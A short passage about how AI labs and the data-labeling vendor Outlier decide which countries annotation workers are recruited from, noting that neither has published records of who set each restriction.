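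It is unclear how often labs themselves choose which countries workers are recruited from. A lab can send a vendor a list of eligible countries or leave the decision to the vendor. Outlier sets eligible countries for each project, so its records should show who asked for each restriction and why, but neither Outlier nor its clients have published them.
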